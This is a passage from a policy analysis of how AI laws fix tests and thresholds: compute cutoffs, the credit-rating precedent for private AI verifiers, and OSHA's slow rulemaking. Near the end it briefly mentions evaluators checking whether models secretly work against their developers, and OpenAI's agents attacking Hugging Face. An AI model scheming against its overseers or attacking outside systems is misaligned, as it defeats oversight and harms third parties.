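The 1988 reactor rule partly addressed this problem. It kept the temperature limit and specified what operators had to prove, but let them choose the method. They had to compare their models with experimental data and account for uncertainty. The NRC accepted a 95 percent level of probability and described suitable methods in non-binding guidance. Operators also had to report within 30 days any errors or changes that together moved the calculated temperature by more than 50°F. The NRC added these up regardless of direction, so that errors in opposite directions could not cancel out.

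The NRC expected three or four new general models and thought that each would take about one staff year to review. That is little work, but the agency could draw on two decades of experience checking companies' calculations and had developed its own computer codes and its own way of measuring their uncertainty. AI regulators have nothing comparable yet. Reactor engineers could test cooling in scaled-down vessels, while AI evaluators have few ways to check whether a test score predicts a catastrophe. There is also no agreed limit for AI that corresponds to the 2,200°F limit for reactors.

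An AI law could still copy the parts of the reactor rule that do not depend on mature science. It could require developers to disclose how much effort their testers put into drawing out a model's abilities, report errors in earlier evaluations, and repeat the evaluations when better methods appear. If legislators want a named test because it is easy to enforce, they could make it a minimum, so that a developer who passed it would still have a broader duty to keep the risk reasonable. An outdated test would then waste some money but would not protect the developer of a dangerous model. Legislators who allow substitutes for the test should avoid the wording of the fuel-economy statute, because a substitute that must give comparable results will repeat the original test's errors.

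## Training-compute thresholds and who can change them

The American frontier AI laws don't specify an evaluation, but they do set a compute threshold, which can go out of date just as a test can. They apply to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's threshold for its strictest duties is 10^25, a tenth as high. A mistake in the American threshold affects every other clause of these laws, because a company that stays below it has no duties under them.

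### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers needed a measure that a company could calculate before it had a finished model to test, and training compute met that need. For several years it also roughly predicted how capable the model would be. Researchers had found "scaling laws", under which a model's errors in predicting text fall at a steady rate as developers add computing power and data. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds two practical advantages. Regulators can track the scarce chips and electricity that large training runs need, and only a few rich companies can afford such runs, so the thresholds don't burden small firms and users.

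The exact figure has little science behind it. Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan report in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that no finding shows models above 10^26 are especially likely to be dangerous. Supporters of California's SB 1047 mostly defended the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4 and Claude 3.

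A developer can estimate the size of a run in one line. Training takes about six operations for every parameter (another word for a model weight) and every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Two of the six process the token, and four work out how to adjust the parameter. Meta has published the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters that it trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

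6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well below the US one. Meta could have calculated the figure before training began, because it chose both numbers.

Outsiders usually have to estimate training compute from chip use instead. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for this model, on chips that can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. At top speed, they would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is over the American threshold of 10^26. The chips averaged about 35 percent of that speed because they spent much of their time waiting for data from one another, so the actual total was below the threshold. Someone who knew the hours but not the average speed could not have told whether the model crossed it.

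People who work on these laws sometimes confuse the units. The staff analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) gives SB 1047's threshold in operations "per second", which measures a computer's speed, not the size of a training run.

### How 10^26 outlived its source

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 brought the threshold of 10^26 operations into American policy in October 2023, requiring developers of models trained with more compute than that to report to the federal government. As Caputo points out, the figure was meant to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce wrote a better definition. Commerce had not replaced it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

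By then California's legislature had already copied the order's wording, "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", into SB 1047, along with its separate figure for large data centres. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, but the same wording came back in SB 53, eight months after the order was revoked, and again in the FRONTIER Act. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number, as did Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill that would have put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the Utah bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the Trump administration wrote to oppose it.

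Each legislature had a sensible reason to copy the definition, since a shared one saves developers work. Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology, which advises the legislature on the definitions, must follow a federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, a threshold that began in a federal order and survived in state law would become federal again, and the department would have a new reason to recommend keeping it.

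In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "systemic risk", its term for the most capable class of models. The developer may argue that the model poses no such risk. The European Commission can also put a model in this class because of its capabilities, regardless of its training compute. Caputo expects the number to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the EU's AI Office has few staff and needs a cutoff.

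The American laws have no second way to cover models below their compute thresholds. A dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would fall outside SB 53. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would not cover it either, because they apply only to frontier models as the bill defines them, which is a serious gap in an emergency power.

### Who can change the number

| Measure | Number | Who can change it | Steps | Changed so far |
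|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Secretary of Commerce or the President | A new technical definition or a new order | Commerce never replaced it; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25, as a presumption | European Commission | A delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block | Not as of July 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26, and over $100 million in computing costs | A state agency for the compute figure; the legislature for the cost figure | Yearly regulations, subject to approval; a new statute | Never in force |
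| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Legislature | Yearly advice from the Department of Technology, then a new statute | No; first advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 text | 10^26, and over $100 million in computing costs | Legislature | A new statute | In March 2026 the legislature adopted California's revenue test for the main duties |
| FRONTIER Act (2026 bill) | 10^26 | Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only; Congress in either direction | A draft rule open to public comment; a new statute | Not law |

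Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the training-compute threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on how the duties for general-purpose models apply still used 10^25 floating-point operations.

California's compute threshold became harder to change between SB 1047 and SB 53. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have had a state agency issue new regulations every year to update which models the law covered, according to the bill's digest. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Committee staff reported that the bill's sponsors replaced that power with a yearly advisory report to meet opponents' objections. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes California's Department of Technology as having broader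 regulatory authority than New York's original act gave, but the department can only make recommendations about the definitions.

The first report is nearly due. The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, showed nothing filed by early August. Under the law, the department must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training whether it is covered. Compute does well on simplicity and advance notice, so a recommendation to abandon it would be surprising. The need for a statute isn't a great obstacle in California, whose legislature passes AI bills every year, but it would be a much greater one in Congress.

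The FRONTIER Act has the oddest arrangement. The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold every two years and set it to cover all models that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances make smaller training runs dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but only Congress could lower it. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) mentions only increases. The restriction on the Under Secretary is presumably meant to assure smaller companies that no official will suddenly bring them under the law.

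### What weakens the measure

Training compute predicts capability less well than it did in 2023, mainly because developers have found other ways to improve models. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

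SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act partly address this by counting compute used for reinforcement learning and later modifications as well as the original run. This matters more than it used to. Observers once assumed that about 99 percent of training compute went into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan report, estimates for the later stages had risen to between 10 and 20 percent. But the threshold counts all operations equally, even though one used for reinforcement learning may add more capability than one used for pretraining.

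No threshold in the table counts inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it answers. Reasoning models do better on many tasks when they have more of it. A developer can also run hundreds of small models in parallel on one task, and nothing guarantees that such a group is safer than a single large model above a threshold. Caputo suggests that regulators also monitor inference compute, data and new algorithms. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports a partial step in this direction, a proposal by a panel of experts advising the governor that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

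Developers can also get around a compute threshold by distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments from a legal research institute, listed distillation, along with better hardware and algorithms, among the developments that could make compute thresholds obsolete.

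Training compute can also fall between successive frontier models. The research group Epoch AI judged in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, a less capable model from earlier that year, because it was getting better returns from the later stages of training on a smaller model. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more again, so the drop may have been temporary. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model.

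SB 53's definition of a frontier model does not specify whether computation used to generate training data counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on a training run and another 2 × 10^25 to have an older model write part of the training text, the total exceeds the threshold only if the writing counts. The definition also does not mention runs that fail and start again. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states with identical wording could settle such questions differently, so that a model would be a frontier model in one state and not in another.

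A fixed threshold may miss dangerous models, and it will also cover more and more ordinary ones. Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, if developers continue to enlarge their training runs. The Californian committee staff cited a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2023. If the starting point is GPT-4, at roughly 2 × 10^25 by outside estimates, the largest runs would now be about 20 times California's threshold. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, describes the yearly review of definitions as the legislature's response to such growth.

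A threshold that rises with the size of the largest training run would avoid this growth in the number of models covered. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run so far would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year. But a company could not tell whether the law applied to it without knowing the size of its rivals' largest runs, which they often keep secret.

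### The $100 million test

Critics of California's SB 1047 complained that the bill would reach small developers as computing power became cheaper. To address this, legislators amended it in 2024 to add a second condition, that the training compute must have cost more than $100 million. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), developers were to calculate this cost using average cloud prices at the start of training.

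At Llama 3.1's efficiency, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 81 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $160 million, so it meets both conditions. If the price fell to 50 cents, $100 million would buy about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, which would become the effective threshold. The cost test would have raised the threshold as computing power got cheaper, without a new rule.

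A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed the weakness of this design. In December 2024 it released V3, and in January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched o1 in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier experiments and research, but even ten times as much would have been well below $100 million.

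V3 would have fallen below SB 1047's compute threshold as well as its cost threshold. The model uses about 37 billion of its parameters on any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. From 2027 a state agency could have lowered SB 1047's compute threshold by regulation, but it could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which the bill fixed in statute and adjusted only for inflation. A model like V3 would therefore have stayed outside the law until the legislature acted, however low the agency set the compute threshold.

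Nobody has shown that V3 or R1 could cause a catastrophe, so excluding them would not by itself have been a failure. But their release showed how quickly a cost that sounded enormous in 2024 could stop identifying frontier models. New York's legislators made some allowance for this in the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost was above $5 million, close to the figure DeepSeek had given for V3.

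### A filter for models or a rule for companies

The usual defence of compute thresholds is that they only need to sort companies roughly. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that compute could be an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny", followed by assessments of risk and of a model's effects in use. The filter is easy to apply, since almost every company can see at once that it is far below the threshold. Including a small developer by mistake also does little harm under a disclosure law such as SB 53, which would mostly require it to publish a report. The harm would be far greater if a legislature later used the same definition to decide who must prove a model safe before release.

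Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather the law regulate companies than individual models. Their entity-based approach would cover any company that spends more than a set amount, for example $1 billion a year, on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. The company's duties would extend to all its frontier work, including things that model-by-model rules miss, such as how it vets employees and guards secret algorithms.

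They compare AI developers to banks. A drug stays the same once it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's products keep changing, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI model that millions of people use constantly faces new attacks and likewise needs continuous monitoring. Company budgets also change more slowly than training methods, and legislators without technical training can understand them. The law would not have to define what counts as a new model, because developers would report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities they had found.

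A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts have long dealt with such tricks, and that there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer for companies behind the frontier. If cheap models became able to help make biological weapons, a law aimed at the biggest spenders would miss many of the developers that mattered. SB 1047's cost test has the same weakness.

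The newer laws already combine compute thresholds with money tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of combination a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 has its $500 million revenue test, and the FRONTIER Act's middle tier requires $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, which averages about a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's yearly figure. Under the revenue tests, a company could raise billions from investors, sell nothing and escape the heavier duties. The money tests also apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations, so a company that spends heavily on smaller models can still be excluded.

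Letting American officials designate developers or models below the compute threshold, as the European Commission can, would probably help more than making the threshold more accurate. The threshold could then stay simple, and its errors would matter less. Companies would object that they could no longer be sure whether the law covered them. Legislators could limit that uncertainty by requiring published evidence of a dangerous capability before officials designated a developer or model.

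## Credit rating agencies: private judgments written into financial rules

Legislators who do not trust themselves to choose a test can leave the judgment to private experts. American financial regulators did this with credit ratings. Congress told them to stop in 2010, but removing the ratings from their rules took more than a decade. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. On Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale, AAA is the best grade, BBB− or higher is "investment grade", and anything lower is "junk".

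### From opinion to licence

John Moody began selling bond ratings to investors in 1909. In 1936, federal regulators barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. The SEC took a more influential step in 1975, when it revised its net capital rule, which sets how much of its own money a securities broker must keep as a cushion against losses. A broker calculating its capital must mark down each security it owns by a set percentage, known as a haircut. The SEC allowed smaller haircuts on bonds that at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" had rated investment grade. In later versions, the haircut on these bonds was 2 to 9 percent, depending on the time left to maturity, against 15 percent or more for most other bonds.

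The SEC needed a list of recognised agencies because a broker could otherwise have paid a new agency to rate all its securities AAA. But the rule never defined "nationally recognized". SEC staff decided by letter which agencies qualified, starting with Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and mainly considered whether investors already relied on an agency's ratings. A new agency could hardly meet that test while its ratings had no legal use. The staff approved four more agencies over the next 25 years, but mergers had reduced the total to three by the end of 2000.

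Other regulators borrowed the list, which saved them from judging bonds themselves. In 2002, Senate staff investigating the collapse of the energy company Enron counted at least eight federal statutes, 47 federal regulations and more than 100 state laws and rules that referred to these agencies' ratings. The agencies had kept Enron at investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy.

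The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that the agencies were by then selling "regulatory licenses". A high grade let a bank or fund buy a bond, or hold it with less capital, so a borrower would pay for the grade even if it gave investors no new information. Under American rules that took effect in 2002, a bank had to hold $4 of capital against $100 of ordinary home mortgages, but only $1.60 against $100 of AAA securities made from such mortgages. On $100 million, the AAA grade freed $2.4 million of capital. If capital cost a bank 10 cents a year more per dollar than borrowed money (an invented figure), the grade saved it $240,000 a year, whether or not the grade was accurate.

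Defenders of the agencies replied that careless ratings would destroy the reputation their business depended on. The economists Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan tested how much the legal status added. DBRS, a Canadian agency, had been rating bonds for years before the SEC staff recognised it in 2003. After that, borrowing costs fell by about 0.39 percentage points for companies that DBRS rated one grade higher than its rivals did. Investors already knew the DBRS ratings, so the change probably came from their new legal use. Ratings still have some value as information, since other studies find that bond prices fall when an agency announces a downgrade.

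### The AAA mortgage securities

The quality of ratings fell most sharply for securities that banks built out of home loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the 2008 crash, reported that Moody's gave its top grade to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006, then downgraded 83 percent of that total, including 73 percent of the total that it cut to junk.

The losses were smaller than the downgrades suggest. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found that private mortgage securities originally rated AAA had lost an average of 2.3 percent by the end of 2013. That was still more than the 1.6 percent in capital that a bank had to hold against them.

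Partnoy's explanation covers only part of this. The agencies had started charging borrowers instead of investors in the early 1970s, before the 1975 rule, so regulation did not create that conflict of interest. The economist Lawrence White pointed to the number of customers. Thousands of companies issued ordinary bonds, so no agency feared losing one of them, but a handful of investment banks put together most of the mortgage securities, and each could take a great deal of business elsewhere. The securities were also new, so the agencies had little history to check their models against.

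It is also unclear whether more agencies would have helped. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that S&P and Moody's gave higher and less accurate ratings in industries where Fitch gained market share. When customers need a high rating for legal reasons, agencies can compete by giving one more readily.

### Taking the ratings out

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law in July 2010, gave federal agencies a year to review their rules. They then had to replace every reference to ratings with a standard of creditworthiness they thought appropriate.

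| Rule | Date of the decision to remove ratings | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| SEC short form for selling bonds to the public | July 2011 | Mainly the amount of bonds the company has sold or has outstanding |
| Bonds that national banks may buy | June 2012 | The bank's own finding that the borrower can repay |
| Bank capital | July 2013 | Fixed percentages, and a formula for securities made from loans |
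| SEC net capital rule | December 2013 | The broker's own finding of "minimal" credit risk, under written procedures |
| SEC fast-track sales of securities made from loans | August 2014 | Certification by the issuer's chief executive and independent review if loans go bad |
| Money market funds | September 2015 | The fund's own finding of minimal credit risk |
| SEC Regulation M, on trading during a bond sale | June 2023 | For ordinary bonds, a modelled chance of default below 0.055 percent over a year |

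The net capital rule therefore relied on ratings for 38 years. The delay was partly bureaucratic, but regulators also struggled to find a substitute. Ratings were public, cheap to use, available for most bonds, and the same whoever held the bond, and no alternative had all these properties. Market prices swing in a panic, and many bonds rarely trade. A bank that judges its own bonds gains from being optimistic. Fixed percentages are hard to game but crude. Under the 2013 American rules, banks using the standard method hold the same capital against a loan to the safest company as against a loan to a weak one. Even the 2023 replacement depends partly on the rating industry, because Moody's sells one of the best-known models for estimating the chance of default.

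Another clause of the Act showed how much the market depended on the agencies. It ended the agencies' special protection from lawsuits over ratings that companies quoted in their sales documents. The agencies then refused to let companies quote their ratings, but SEC rules required ratings in the documents for many loan-backed securities. Sales of these securities stalled at once, and the SEC's staff suspended the requirement the day after the Act became law.

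International regulators also considered removing ratings from their rules but kept them. In December 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets bank standards for the main financial centres, proposed replacing ratings with measures such as a company's revenue and debt. Banks and supervisors objected that the substitutes were complex and measured risk poorly. The committee brought ratings back a year later, and its final 2017 standard keeps them but also requires banks to do their own checks. A 2013 EU regulation aimed to remove ratings from EU financial rules by 2020, if alternatives existed. The European Commission concluded in 2016 that nothing could fully replace them.

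By the standard of Liebowitz and Margolis, then, some of this persistence was not a mistake. Ratings also remain in US state insurance regulation and in many private investment contracts. In 2020, ten years after Congress told agencies to stop relying on ratings, the Federal Reserve used them to decide which companies' bonds it would buy during the pandemic.

### What the new arrangements give an AI verifier

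California Governor Newsom signed two verification bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the voluntary White House Accord.

| | Credit ratings before 2010 | SB 813 | AB 1405 | White House Accord |
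|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier gets | A place on a short official list | State designation as an expert | A registration number, compulsory from 2029 for anyone auditing compliance with state AI law | Access by agreement with the developer |
| What its client gets | Lower capital requirements for buyers of its bonds | Evidence that may count in a lawsuit | An audit that meets state rules | Proof of keeping a promise |
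| Legal duty to hire one | Rarely, but many buyers needed the rating | None | None | None |
| Who chooses the method | The agency | The verifier proposes it and the state reviews it | The auditor, following industry standards where they exist | The developer and the assessor |

SB 813 at first copied the regulatory licence much more closely. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early draft that made certification an affirmative defence, so a developer whose model had injured someone could have defeated the lawsuit by showing that a private body had certified the model. It also describes a later draft that weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person would have had to disprove. Under either version, developers would have paid for a certificate's legal effect, however little the testing revealed.

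The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states only that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A law firm's briefing, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, says courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor but calls the phrase unclear. The clause does not specify which side the audit should help. It refers to an audit having taken place, whatever the result, and an AB 1405 report must describe any deficiencies and gaps in the evidence. A plaintiff could use such a report against the company that paid for it. Developers may therefore order few audits, leaving verifiers with too little work rather than the captive market that rating agencies had.

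AB 1405 requires less skill of auditors than SB 813. An applicant must describe its services and methods, pay a fee and follow independence rules, but does not have to pass an examination. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work and from negotiating for a job with the client during an audit. Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but legislators dropped that rule. Research on rating agencies suggests that the omission matters, since analysts who left to join a company they rated had tended to favour it in the months before they moved. The law also treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its independence and reporting rules, which may help accounting firms more than specialist AI testers.

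Under the Accord, the developer controls access. OpenAI has agreements with four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro reports that OpenAI has promised these groups access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. That is probably more than any rating agency got from an issuer of mortgage securities. But no law requires OpenAI to continue, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

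### Where the rating pattern could return

AI verifiers most resemble credit rating agencies in how few customers they have. Frontier developers are about as few as the banks that assembled mortgage securities, so a verifier that loses one client may lose a large part of its income. SB 813 lets developers pay verifiers at market rates, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. Developers therefore can't pay for a favorable result, but verifiers can still fear losing the next contract. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI had given it to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI*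 (2026).

AI verifiers are also harder to check than rating agencies. Thousands of companies borrow every year, and within a few years anyone can compare their ratings with their defaults. A verifier who judges that a model is unlikely to help cause a catastrophe may be wrong for a long time before a catastrophe occurs. In this respect, verifying AI is more like rating new mortgage securities than rating ordinary company bonds, where the ratings generally held up better.

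California's scheme lacks other parts of the pattern. The state will publish its entry criteria and must review them regularly, and it can withdraw a verifier's designation for conflicts of interest or incompetence. The SEC's staff had no comparable published criteria for most of the period from 1975 to 2006, when Congress created a registration system. More importantly, no California statute yet gives anybody a legal advantage for holding a favourable verdict, so later rules have little to copy.

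That could change soon. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued nine days after signing the bills, moved the deadline for the SB 813 criteria from January 2028 to May 2027 and the opening of the register from 2029 to December 2027. It also asked for advice on requiring developers to submit their safety documents for verification under "standards determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization". If the legislature adopted that wording, a private company would decide which standards were adequate and whether its client had met them, as the rating agencies did.

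The recommendations that came back in November were safer. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a system of compulsory verification in which the state would set the baseline standards. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verifiers would turn these standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. Compulsory verification would create the captive demand that SB 813 avoids, so the other safeguards would matter much more. The same would be true of the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

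The most direct answer to conflicts of interest is for the state to choose the verifier, an idea the expert panel asked California to consider. American insurance regulators tried something similar in 2009 and 2010, when they stopped using ratings for mortgage securities and hired two investment firms, PIMCO and BlackRock, to estimate the losses. Bo Becker and Marcus Opp calculated that the new system required insurers to hold about $3.7 billion of capital against these securities in 2012, compared with about $19.4 billion under the old one. The drop doesn't show that the firms' estimates were too low, because the regulators had also changed the formula for turning estimates into capital requirements. But it shows that choosing the assessor is not enough if the industry can influence that formula.

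### Speed of learning

The case for using private verifiers anyway is that they may learn faster than a government agency. A verifier can change a test as soon as models start to recognise it, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually needs. It can also pay salaries closer to what developers pay and compare practices at several companies. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that frontier companies hold much of the technical expertise. Private verifiers are one way to obtain that expertise without writing a method into law. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised on the November recommendations, had earlier proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments set the required outcomes and license competing private regulators to achieve them.

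The invented example from the earlier sections suggests what this speed could be worth. With a test that ages badly, the expected cost of a mandate is 30 − 18*r*, where *r* is the chance of updating the test. Raising that chance by 0.2 lowers the expected cost by 3.6, which is more than a third of the yearly cost of the mandate itself.

Credit ratings show the limit of this benefit. The agencies could change their methods freely and often did, but regulators took decades to remove the legal references to their ratings. Delegation makes a test easier to revise but can make the delegation itself harder to revise, because other rules come to depend on the verifier's answer. In the example, *r* is both the chance that a legislature gets a better test and the chance that it removes a bad verifier, although the first could easily be high while the second is low.

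The software industry objects to California's system for a different reason. The trade association BSA called a state framework for verifiers "premature" and welcomed amendments in August that removed a proposed state commission and the state's duty to write minimum standards. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the association feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing, whereas OpenAI supported both bills. The worry about locking in immature standards is reasonable, but removing state standards makes the rating problem worse if verification later becomes compulsory, because the state will then have to rely on the verifier's standard to decide what a passing result means.

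A legislature can keep this dependence small by limiting what a verifier's favourable verdict does. If a regulator uses the verdict only as evidence for its own decision, the state can replace a poor verifier by hiring another. But if insurers and government buyers rely on the verdict instead of judging for themselves, and other states write it into their laws, each will need a substitute before the state can drop the verifier.

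## Why agencies are slow to update technical rules

In the United States, agencies write most of the law's technical detail as regulations. An agency can therefore correct an outdated limit or test without waiting for Congress, and several AI proposals rely on officials to do this. But the procedure for revising a regulation can take so long that the technology changes first. Legal scholars call this slowing of rulemaking "ossification" and disagree about how common it is.

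### From draft to court

Researchers have documented delays especially well at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety standards. An OSHA standard goes through the steps below, most of which also apply to other agencies' major rules.

| Step | What happens | Time limit or usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | OSHA studies the hazard, visits workplaces and estimates what industry can achieve | None |
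| Small-business panel | Officials consult small companies about a draft | 60 days |
| White House review of the proposal | The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) examines costs and benefits | 90 days, with extensions |
| Public comment | OSHA publishes the proposal and anyone may respond | Usually 30 to 60 days, longer with hearings |
| Final drafting | OSHA revises the text and answers the important comments | None |
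| White House review of the final rule | OMB examines the rule again | 90 days, with extensions |
| Waiting period | Congress can vote to overturn the rule | 60 days for major rules |
| Court review | Employers or unions can sue | 60 days to file, no limit for the ruling |

The steps before a lawsuit that have a fixed or usual length add up to about a year, but OSHA normally takes much longer. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that 58 OSHA standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took from 15 months to 19 years, and more than seven years on average. A witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, that the average was seven years and nine months, and that over a quarter had taken more than ten years. At that average pace, a rule begun in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4,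 would be ready in December 2030.

Most of the time therefore goes into preparation and drafting, which have no deadline, and the prospect of a lawsuit makes both longer. According to BuildingGreen, OSHA must support its standards with "substantial evidence in the record considered as a whole", while most agencies only have to avoid being "arbitrary and capricious". OSHA took 12 years to set its 2006 limit for hexavalent chromium, a metal compound used in making stainless steel. Losing in court can delay a rule for almost as long. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 because OSHA had not first shown that the old one left a significant risk. The limit of 1 part per million did not take effect until 1987.

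Review by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is a more disputed cause of delay. An advocate for faster rules told a Senate hearing that OMB takes from a few months to a few years to review an OSHA rule, according to the law firm Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*. But The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a study of 150 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules that found barely any link between OMB review and how long a rule took.

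OSHA can also issue a temporary emergency standard at once if workers face grave danger, and then has six months to replace it with a permanent one. As of 2012, it had not used this power since 1983. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it ordered large employers to require vaccination or regular testing, but the Supreme Court blocked the order in January 2022. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would be open to similar challenges.

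### Exposure limits from 1971

OSHA's limits on workers' exposure to chemicals show how adopting rules quickly can make them harder to change later. In 1970 Congress gave OSHA two years to adopt existing standards without the usual procedure. In 1971 OSHA adopted limits for several hundred substances, mostly from a list that a professional association had published in 1968.

In 1989 OSHA tried to update its 1971 workplace exposure limits with a single rule that tightened 212 limits and added 164 new ones. A federal appeals court threw out the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that the old limit left a significant risk and that industry could meet the new one. OSHA went back to the 1971 limits and has replaced only a few since. It now tells employers that many of its limits are outdated and publishes stricter recommendations beside them.

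This is a clearer case of lock-in than most of the others. Better limits exist, and OSHA would not choose the old ones today, since it has already tried to replace them. The old limits survive because OSHA could adopt them in bulk but has to justify each replacement separately. An AI law could create the same problem if it let an agency adopt the industry's current evaluations in bulk and then required it to defend every change in court.

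### How common the delay is

Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, gave the classic account of ossification in a 1992 article. He argued that rulemaking had become "increasingly rigid and burdensome" since the mid-1970s because courts, presidents and Congress had all added requirements. He mainly blamed judges. Under "hard look" review, which appeals courts developed in the 1970s, an agency must explain its decision in detail, consider alternatives and justify any departure from past policy. McGarity thought that agencies would respond by regulating less, taking longer, abandoning proposals or using informal substitutes for rules. The federal car safety agency's record seemed to support him. It lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over recalls, and it largely stopped writing new standards and recalled defective cars instead.

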